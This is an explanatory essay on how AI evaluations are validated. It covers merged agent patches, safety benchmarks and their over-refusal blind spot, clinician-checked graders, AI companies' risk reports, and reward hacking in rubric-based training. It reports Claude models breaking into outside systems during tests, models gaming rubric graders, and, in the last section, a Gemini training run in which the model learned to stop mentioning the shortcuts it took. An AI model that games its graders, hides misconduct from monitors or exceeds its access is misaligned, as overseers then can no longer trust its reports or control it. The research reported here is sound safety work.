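A patch that promises to make software faster can be tested more directly, by timing the program before and after. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and projects had merged. They ran the old and new versions 12 times each at three workload sizes and judged each fix on the largest. To count as a success, a fix had to cut the running time by a meaningful amount and match any figure claimed in its description.

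Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded and 3 made the software faster, but by less than claimed. The other 9 produced no significant gain or made things worse. The researchers also generated extra tests for the changed lines, which showed that 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless.

These 30 fixes aren't a random sample, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that changed at least one test and that they could rebuild and time without, say, a database or a graphics card. The 9 failures are good evidence that maintainers merge useless performance fixes, but the rate elsewhere may not be 30%.

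Such mistakes happen partly because many merges involve hardly any review. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound, merged a fix by Codex four minutes after opening it, without a comment. The fix was supposed to store some calculated frequencies so that zooming wouldn't recalculate them. But the new code checks a value that it never stores, so it repeats the calculation for decoded audio every time. People who use Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually merge their own agent's work, and Qi and colleagues found that 209 of 306 such merges took less than an hour.

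Maintainers' decisions also tracked how often their project had merged agent pull requests before. In a larger set of 1,105 performance fixes, projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the new ones, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may receive better patches, but the kind of inefficiency a fix addressed and the presence of tests were both weak predictors of whether a project would merge it.

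Rejection was no clear sign of a bad fix either. Of the 23 rejected fixes that Qi and colleagues could run, 6 achieved roughly what was promised and another 4 achieved part of it. These results can't be compared with those for the merged fixes, because the rejected fixes were tested with fewer runs and a different standard. In the larger set, 61% of rejections had no stated reason, so a researcher who treats each of these as a judgment of the code may be including rejections from projects that don't want agents' work at all.

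A merge recorded on GitHub is therefore a much weaker reference standard than the decisions in METR's study, where paid maintainers examined each patch without knowing its author. Even careful reviewers can overlook a fault, especially one they would have to run the code to notice. If METR's maintainers missed such faults, some of the AI patches they accepted were inadequate too, and passing the tests was even weaker evidence of adequacy than the merge rate implies. For a claim about speed, timing the program is a better standard than either the tests or the maintainer's opinion. But the maintainer is still the better judge of whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code, which timing doesn't measure.

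## Rule checks in safety evaluations of AI systems

Programmers can run a patch to see whether it works, but safety evaluators can't wait to see whether someone comes to harm after talking to a chatbot, so they score a feature of its reply. In early safety benchmarks, that feature was often whether the model had refused.

### Refusal as a proxy for safety

An early check typically sent a model a list of harmful requests and passed any reply that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". The idea is reasonable, because a model that declines to explain how to build a bomb has withheld the dangerous information.

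But "I'm sorry your ex is ignoring you. To read her messages, you'll first need..." also contains the phrase, so the check wrongly passes it. The check can also fail harmless replies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that the much older GPT-2 could not. If asked for a weapon design, GPT-2 would probably ramble without refusing, and the check would fail it even though the reply couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

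An LLM grader can tell a real refusal from a polite opening, but a real refusal can still be the wrong reply. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, yet a model passes a refusal check only if it refuses to explain how. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to detect such needless refusals, known as over-refusal, using harmless questions that sound dangerous.

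A benchmark of only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. It then refuses 19 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, so 72% of its refusals are mistakes. The benchmark would measure only the 95% refusal rate on harmful requests. Some of the mistakes may also be dangerous, such as refusing to tell a parent how many tablets would hurt a toddler who has just opened the bottle.

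Rubrics for advice can also reward answers for leaving information out. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The rubrics give points both for including facts and for avoiding errors. One question is about Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. An answer can earn 13 points for correct facts and 8 for avoiding two false statements. A reply that says nothing about Tor makes neither false statement, so it gets 8 of the 21 points, or 38%, on the factual items.

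Yu and colleagues examine AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its grader gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for a refusal, and the main result is the share of replies that score 1. The grader's scores agreed well with people's (kappa 0.86). This agreement is good evidence that the grader recognises refusals, but it can't show that refusing was the best reply or that the ambiguous replies were any less safe.

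Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, in 2025, it began judging whether the output was safe, which allows a model to answer part of a request or to answer in general terms. For example, a student who asks how nerve agents affect the body can get an explanation that doesn't include how to make them.

Judging the content of a response is closer to what people mean by safety, because any harm comes from what the model writes. It is also harder. Almost any reader can spot a refusal, but only someone who knows chemistry can tell whether a paragraph reveals too much. LLM graders had a similar difficulty with medical answers because they often needed to know the correct threshold to notice a wrong one.

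A safety check that counts only harmful content can pass a useless reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) describes MIRROR-Eval, in which a model plays a user in a suicidal crisis and a grader flags harmful and protective behaviour in each of the chatbot's replies. A conversation without harmful flags is rated "green" even if it has no protective flags. Liao and colleagues warn that a green rating does not necessarily mean the crisis support was adequate.

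### The critique of safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that they are an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe to deploy. Their main criticisms are that the benchmarks cover too few kinds of risk, leave out how likely and severe the harm is, and rely on scores with no established connection to real harm.

They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) use fixed prompts to test only for risks that researchers already know about. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers have anticipated, and only 2 look for failures that nobody foresaw.

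The 81% is less damaging than it sounds, because a test for a known risk can be valid for that risk, and a surprising failure becomes a known risk once someone writes a test for it. The problem arises when a developer treats a good score on known risks as evidence of general safety. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out, so many readers get little warning against that inference.

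The criticism about likelihood and severity is stronger. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. In an invented example of what this can hide, a benchmark tests two systems on equal numbers of two kinds of dangerous request. One kind makes up 1 in 100 real messages, and the other 1 in 10,000.

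| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the common kind | 1% | 9% |
| Failure rate on the rare kind | 9% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the benchmark | 5% | 5% |
| Common failures per million messages | 100 | 900 |
| Rare failures per million messages | 9 | 1 |

The systems tie on the benchmark, but in use B fails about eight times as often. If a rare failure does $s$ times as much harm as a common one, the totals are

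$$100 + 9s \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 900 + s \quad\text{for B},$$

so A is the more dangerous system whenever $s$ is above 100. That could easily be true if the common requests are for insults and the rare ones are for help with a poison.

Evaluators seldom have good values for these quantities. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues designed their own estimates of real-world risk to be correct only to the nearest power of ten. With uncertainty that large, an evaluator might be unable to tell which of the two systems is worse, but would still know that the tie means very little.

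It seems wrong to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and add a safety margin, as they recommend. Many safety benchmarks consist of attacks designed to make a model fail, and a successful attack shows that a kind of failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. If a fifth of such attacks succeed, it doesn't follow that at least a fifth of ordinary conversations go badly.

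The last criticism is that scores don't directly measure harm. For example, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how much harm a point on the scale represents. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 benchmarks (68%) test isolated replies, although people have long conversations with chatbots.

Like Bean and colleagues' review, this review mainly covers how researchers build and justify their benchmarks. It doesn't compare scores with injuries or complaints, so it can't show which benchmarks are misleading. Its conclusion still holds, because a developer who calls a system safe based on a score has to supply the missing evidence.

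### Doctors' ratings of single replies and whole conversations

Some researchers have begun to supply part of that evidence by comparing safety graders with clinicians. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis. Each simulated user had an aim, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief, and tried for up to ten turns to draw out an unsafe reply. LLM graders scored the chatbot's behaviour in each exchange and over the whole conversation, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The study covers 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

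To validate the grader's scores for single exchanges, the researchers had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges without seeing those scores. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a doctor's ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange.

A correlation of 0.49 looks poor, but much of the noise comes from the doctors. If 0.41 is taken as the reliability of one doctor's ratings, Spearman's correction puts the grader's correlation with the doctors' common view at

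$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.41}} \approx 0.77.$$

The grader therefore ranks exchanges fairly well. It is less clear whether its scores mean the same as a doctor's, because the researchers removed differences in strictness between doctors before calculating the correlations. This matters if a developer wants to step in whenever a reply scores 7 or more.

The doctors may also have been the wrong experts. Only ten reported a specialty, of whom six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. Weilnhammer and colleagues' main claim is that replies that seem kind in isolation can build up into harm, for example by gradually confirming a psychotic user's fears. A family doctor who sees only one warm reply from a conversation can hardly judge whether it contributes to such harm.

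The comparison for whole conversations is therefore more relevant. A psychiatrist scored 270 conversations, and the intraclass correlation between those scores and the grader's was 0.73. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from disagreement between the raters.

The psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, the paper's first author, who also helped write the simulated users and choose which risks to score. The 0.73 is good evidence that the grader applies the researchers' idea of risk much as one of them does. A psychiatrist outside the project might have a different idea of risk.

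The study also didn't follow any real patients, so nobody knows whether people who have high-scoring conversations get worse. Its simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the results can't set a minimum for how often real conversations go wrong, even though the researchers call those results a "risk floor".

The chatbot ranking may also be biased towards Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average score, 1.02, when Claude models served as both the simulated users and the graders. When GPT-5 was used for both, Sonnet's average rose to 1.9. The researchers compare this with the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that figure comes from the Claude graders. In another test, models gave their own outputs lower concern scores than other graders did. Sonnet's lead may well be real, but this comparison doesn't rule out bias.

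### When clinicians disagree about the right reply

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, using a 22-item rubric developed with clinicians. Before the main test, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three reading each one. They decided whether each item applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

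The grader matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions. Most of these were about whether an item applied, which is often obvious. An item on eating disorders, for instance, doesn't apply to a conversation about a break-up. The grader and the majority both rated the chatbot's reply in only 58 cases, and agreement on those was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers also had to leave out 46 decisions on which no two clinicians agreed, and these were presumably among the hardest.

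The 58 validation cases average fewer than three for each of the 22 items. The study reports that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the scenarios where those signs appeared. That figure may be right, but the validation is too small to confirm it for that item.

Agreement among the clinicians was even lower, at 0.55. Mock and colleagues attribute this to real differences in judgement. The clinicians disagreed partly about how far a chatbot should ask about dangers a teenager hasn't mentioned, since the questions might introduce new worries. Both positions are defensible, so training a grader to match the majority would favour one side of a clinical dispute.

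The clinicians also had trouble telling a partly met item from a missed one, and one of the study's main results depends on that distinction. The researchers ran each conversation with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction to the chatbot to treat the user as a teenager and put safety first. With the prompt, failures on the item about emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But partly met replies rose from 42% to 67%, so the share that fully met the item rose only from 4% to 18%. If partly met replies counted as failures, the failure rate would have fallen from 96% to 82%.

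### Validating marks, definitions and thresholds

Other studies have validated something narrower than safety. For HelpBench, the grader's scores correlated 0.96 with experts' scores on factual items and 0.78 on items about delivery, such as tone and relevance. The experts had written the rubrics, and the researchers revised the grader's instructions until the correlation stopped improving. The results suggest that a model can mark these items much as the experts who wrote them would, especially the factual ones.

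Six experts assessed MIRROR-Eval's definitions of the behaviours its grader looks for, and mostly agreed with them. Their agreement supports the content of the rubric, but it does not show that the grader's marks are accurate. One harmful flag in 20 replies is enough to turn a conversation "red", so a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, independently of each other, would turn 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46% of safe conversations red.

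Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful flag in 46.7% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5. False alarms at that rate couldn't explain all the flags, since they would produce an average of 0.6 per conversation and the study found an average of 1.4. The average number of flags is probably a better guide than the share of conversations with any flag.

*Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) compared answers in English and Bengali to questions on subjects such as cybersecurity. Roy decided in advance to use the grader only if it agreed with a human reviewer on every one of its "safety checks". It agreed on 25 of 30. After Roy revised the instructions, it agreed on 95 of 99 in a second test on new material.

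The reviewer then rated the disputed cases again, mixed with undisputed ones, without knowing which were which. Six ratings changed, all towards the grader's, and the grader now passed with 99 out of 99. The reviewer kept all 62 ratings on the undisputed cases, so the changes probably weren't random. But nobody looked for cases where the reviewer and the grader had made the same mistake. Roy acknowledges this and gives 95 out of 99 as the result before the ratings changed. In a later sample of 60 answers from the study itself, agreement was 93%.

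Even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence about harm, because these safety checks mostly concern claims that contradict the question or known facts. In one case, a user's files had suddenly become unreadable, and a model's Bengali answer suggested restoring the system to an earlier date, which can destroy evidence of the attack. The answer failed the safety check for overstating how effective a restore would be. A separate rubric item caught the danger to the evidence.

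The study also shows that a check's result depends on what it counts. The share of answers that met every requirement was 9.3 percentage points lower in Bengali, because more of the information in the Bengali answers was wrong or incomplete. A check for missing content would not have found this difference, because models left out critical information about equally often in both languages.

### Standards that ask for judgement

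A company can settle some disputes about the right reply by writing down how its model should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and sets firm rules only for a few high-stakes matters. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar choice when it required defence lawyers to be reasonable but declined to list what a reasonable lawyer does.

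The firm rules are the easiest to check, but checking them still takes some judgement. If a rule forbids serious help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, someone has to decide what help counts as serious. An evaluator can test for something more definite, such as whether the output contains a recipe, but a pass then means only that the output has no recipe.

Turning the rest of such a document into rubric items loses more. The item "suggests telling a parent" suits most troubled teenagers but is dangerous advice for one whose parent is violent. The rubric's writer can add "where it is safe to do so", and Mock and colleagues allow for unsafe adults in their rubric. But the grader then has to judge what is safe, as with "urgent care where appropriate".

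An evaluator could instead give a grader the whole document and ask whether a reply follows it. This avoids relying on a narrow list of rules, but graders might agree only because they misread the document in the same way. This risk is greatest if the grader is a model that learned its behaviour from the same document.

Mock and colleagues' study suggests a better approach, changing one fact and checking whether the reply changes when it should. They copied conversations at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Without the added prompt, the failure rate on the item about diagnosing mental illness was 11.8 percentage points higher when the teenager pushed back. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and it replied that nobody could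 diagnose this from a chat. Five replies later, after repeated pressure and with no important new symptoms, it called PTSD likely.

An evaluator can call this bad judgement without a complete account of good judgement, as long as they agree that a teenager's insistence is no evidence of illness. The grader's errors also partly cancel out if it makes them equally often in both copies. However, the method covers only the changes that somebody thinks of making.

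The same study has some evidence on how well models follow written standards. With its added prompt, which drew on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, failures across all items fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The prompt told chatbots to avoid romantic roleplay, and failures on that item fell from 26% to 5%. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A chatbot can follow an instruction to avoid romance fairly easily, but an instruction to put safety first doesn't help much if the chatbot fails to detect the danger.

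### A risk report and the evidence in it

AI companies also publish documents about the dangers of their own models. Anthropic began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described it as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose, and rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible".

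One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low and supports this with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

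Anthropic's report covers the main threats, states its claims, admits limitations and has had an outside review, so it would pass a checklist of those items. Passing would show that Anthropic produced the kind of report its policy calls for, but not that the report establishes that the risk is low. American judges used a similar test when they accepted an employer's grievance procedure as a sign of fair treatment.

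METR, the organisation that ran the study of code maintainers, considered that question in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can think a risk is probably low and still find the evidence too weak to rule it out.

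They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of no higher risk is therefore less reassuring, just as passing a rule check is weak evidence of adequacy when the check catches few bad outputs.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search that missed a serious case. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had overlooked some records of tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

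The second search is much more convincing because it covered much more. But finding all four known cases is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it would catch. A search that detects only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review for METR "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the company's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every section of the public report and still come away with too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

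Access to evidence was a bigger problem when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

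A stricter list of required contents wouldn't solve this, because researchers don't yet know what it should include. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without learning whether those tests could have found the danger.

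Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer apply to a more capable model, even if its report were equally thorough and included every required section.

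## When a model is trained to pass the check

The company with the overdose chatbot could use its rubric to train the chatbot as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, so an answer's adequacy affects training only through its score.

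Training a model to pass a check can ruin the check, even if it worked well before. In an invented example, clinicians judge 1,000 replies from a chatbot that has not had this training, and the company compares their verdicts with a single rubric item, whether each reply names an emergency number.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that name a number | 400 | 1,000 |
| Adequate replies among them | 360 | 480 |
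| Adequate replies that name no number | 120 | 0 |
| Chance that a passing reply is adequate | 90% | 48% |

Before training, the item is a good sign of adequacy, because replies that give a number usually also tell the person to ring it now. Training then rewards giving a number, and the chatbot learns to include one in every reply without changing anything else. The pass rate rises from 40% to 100%, but the number of adequate replies stays at 480, so a pass no longer helps distinguish adequate replies from inadequate ones. The clinicians made no mistakes, and the company's validation study was correct about the replies it covered.

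### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Replies with higher rubric scores are usually more adequate, and a developer who trains a model to score highly is using that regularity for control.

Using a measure as a target makes it less reliable when something easier than better work also raises the score. A child who practises for a test of random multiplication problems has to learn to multiply, because there is no easier way to pass. The common short version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

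Those easier ways come from Messick's two threats to validity. If a grader gives long replies higher scores, which is construct-irrelevant variance, training makes replies longer. If no rubric item covers delay, which is construct underrepresentation, the advice to ring now can become hard to find among other material without lowering the score.

A threat to validity that looks small before training can become large. For example, length might account for only 5% of the variation in rubric scores because the untrained model's replies are all about equally long. That figure doesn't predict how a reply four times as long would score, and the untrained model may never have written one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without improving at what the score was meant to measure.

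### Credit for items that answers didn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of reward hacking. The grader may credit an answer for rubric items it didn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts with machine-written rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

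A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores did not affect training, so any difference between them and the training grader's scores had to come from the graders. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of items and the strong grader on 92.1%.

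Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

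The share of wrong credits could rise without the grader making more mistakes. If the grader wrongly credits 40 new items in every period while genuine improvements fall from 60 to 20, the share rises from 40% to 67%. The scores are therefore better evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in wrongly credited items.

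Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit by the cause of the mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of an item. For example, an item might ask for an emergency number and a warning not to wait, and the answer gives only the number. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or had not supported, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

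*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this kind of leniency on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything in each answer that met the item. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. One item required the model to ask where a patient lived, and an answer that said only that guidelines differ between regions got the credit.

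The Scale AI panel is a reference standard made of models, so its judgments can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the graders with medical experts' marks on about 3,200 items, using a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet items. The three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, and the strong training grader scored 80.2. When the panel rejects something that the strong grader has credited, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. There is more reason to trust the panel over the weak grader, which scored 76.3. However, the answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained on these rubrics, so the panel's agreement with experts may not hold for answers from models that had.

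Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training grader's score kept rising to the end or nearly so, so it is useless for deciding when to stop training. But the new measure tracks how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is any good.

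### What the rubric left out

With the strong grader, the medical model did learn its rubric. To test whether its answers had improved overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

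They also rated the answers without the rubric from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the safety rating fell a little. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

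The judges were language models, and no human expert compared these answers. Their instructions may also have favoured the original model. The researchers told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and defined the factual correctness ratings by the number of false claims. At the same error rate, an answer nearly three times as long has nearly three times as many false claims. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the "contains something" items made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from length alone. The extra false claims still matter for patients, because each one is another chance of harm.

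Stronger graders reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Each combination of subject and grader had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Dropping items at random

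A model can exploit a rubric item more easily if every training step scores it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes omitting a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. If "well organised" counts on only half the steps, putting a tidy summary at the top of every answer is a less dependable way to earn a high score.

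They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to mark answers to questions from two other benchmarks. The figures below are for the largest model with about half of the items dropped. The late score is the average over training steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Best score, full rubric | Best score, items dropped | Late score, full rubric | Late score, items dropped |
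|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropping items mostly slowed the decline after the best score. Late in training, the biggest gains from dropping items were about 3 points on HealthBench-Hard, with a medium-sized model, and 7 points on ResearchQA. In one case with the smallest model, there was no gain. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its best point would have had a better model than one who dropped items and trained to the end. But to find that point, the developer needs a more trusted grader than the one used in training, and Yang and colleagues say theirs cost 20 times as much.

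Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items express the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar items as a block, which helped further at every model size.

The stronger grader was still marking rubric items, so these results are about the grader's mistakes and the model's reliance on particular items. Randomly omitting items can't add a requirement that the rubric never had. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find missing requirements before training. One model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch the fault. For example, the bad answer might name Paris as France's capital but put it in Asia. Rubrics revised this way favoured the better of two answers 77.1%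 of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

### Making the items count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points. Its researchers trained a model on an ordinary rubric, and the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both physician-written items for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In a weighted sum, the easy points in such a reply make up for the missed decision.

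Protocol-level rubrics, the proposed remedy, sort the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Cognition's blockers and AISI's ladder work on a similar principle.

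Grouping changes what training pays for. If the items in a group are independent and item $j$ has probability $p_j$ of being met, the benefit of making item $i$ more likely is proportional to

$$\prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

the chance that the answer meets all the others. In a group of three, that is 0.81 if the other two items are each 90% likely, and 0.01 if they are each 10% likely. An easy item therefore earns almost nothing in a group that the answer would otherwise fail. In a weighted sum, it pays the same in both cases.

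The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several kinds of reward and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on items that a consensus of physicians had endorsed. Training didn't use these consensus items.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
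| Items added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items added up, answers kept shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness by 10.8 points compared with adding up the items, and also raised coverage. The trained model still scored well below the original on appropriateness, and its answers were still about three times as long on average. Points still add up across groups, so padding can still raise the score.

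Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed their similar result to what the rubrics left out. Grouping the same items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness (8.9 of 28.1 points), which is good evidence that adding up points caused some of the loss. Missing requirements may well explain some of the remaining two-thirds. Length alone is a poor explanation, because cutting answers by 42% recovered only about one point. These scores also came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which applied items written by physicians.

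### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that only works on the test cases.

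*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

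The penalty measured whether the model wrote about shortcuts. Before training, this was a good sign of whether it took them, because it mentioned 88.8% of those it took. Training made that connection unreliable, as it did with the emergency number and the urgent advice in the invented example. By the end, a monitor looking for such mentions could have caught at most 63.6% of the shortcuts. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse.

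In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to others. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Gains that were real

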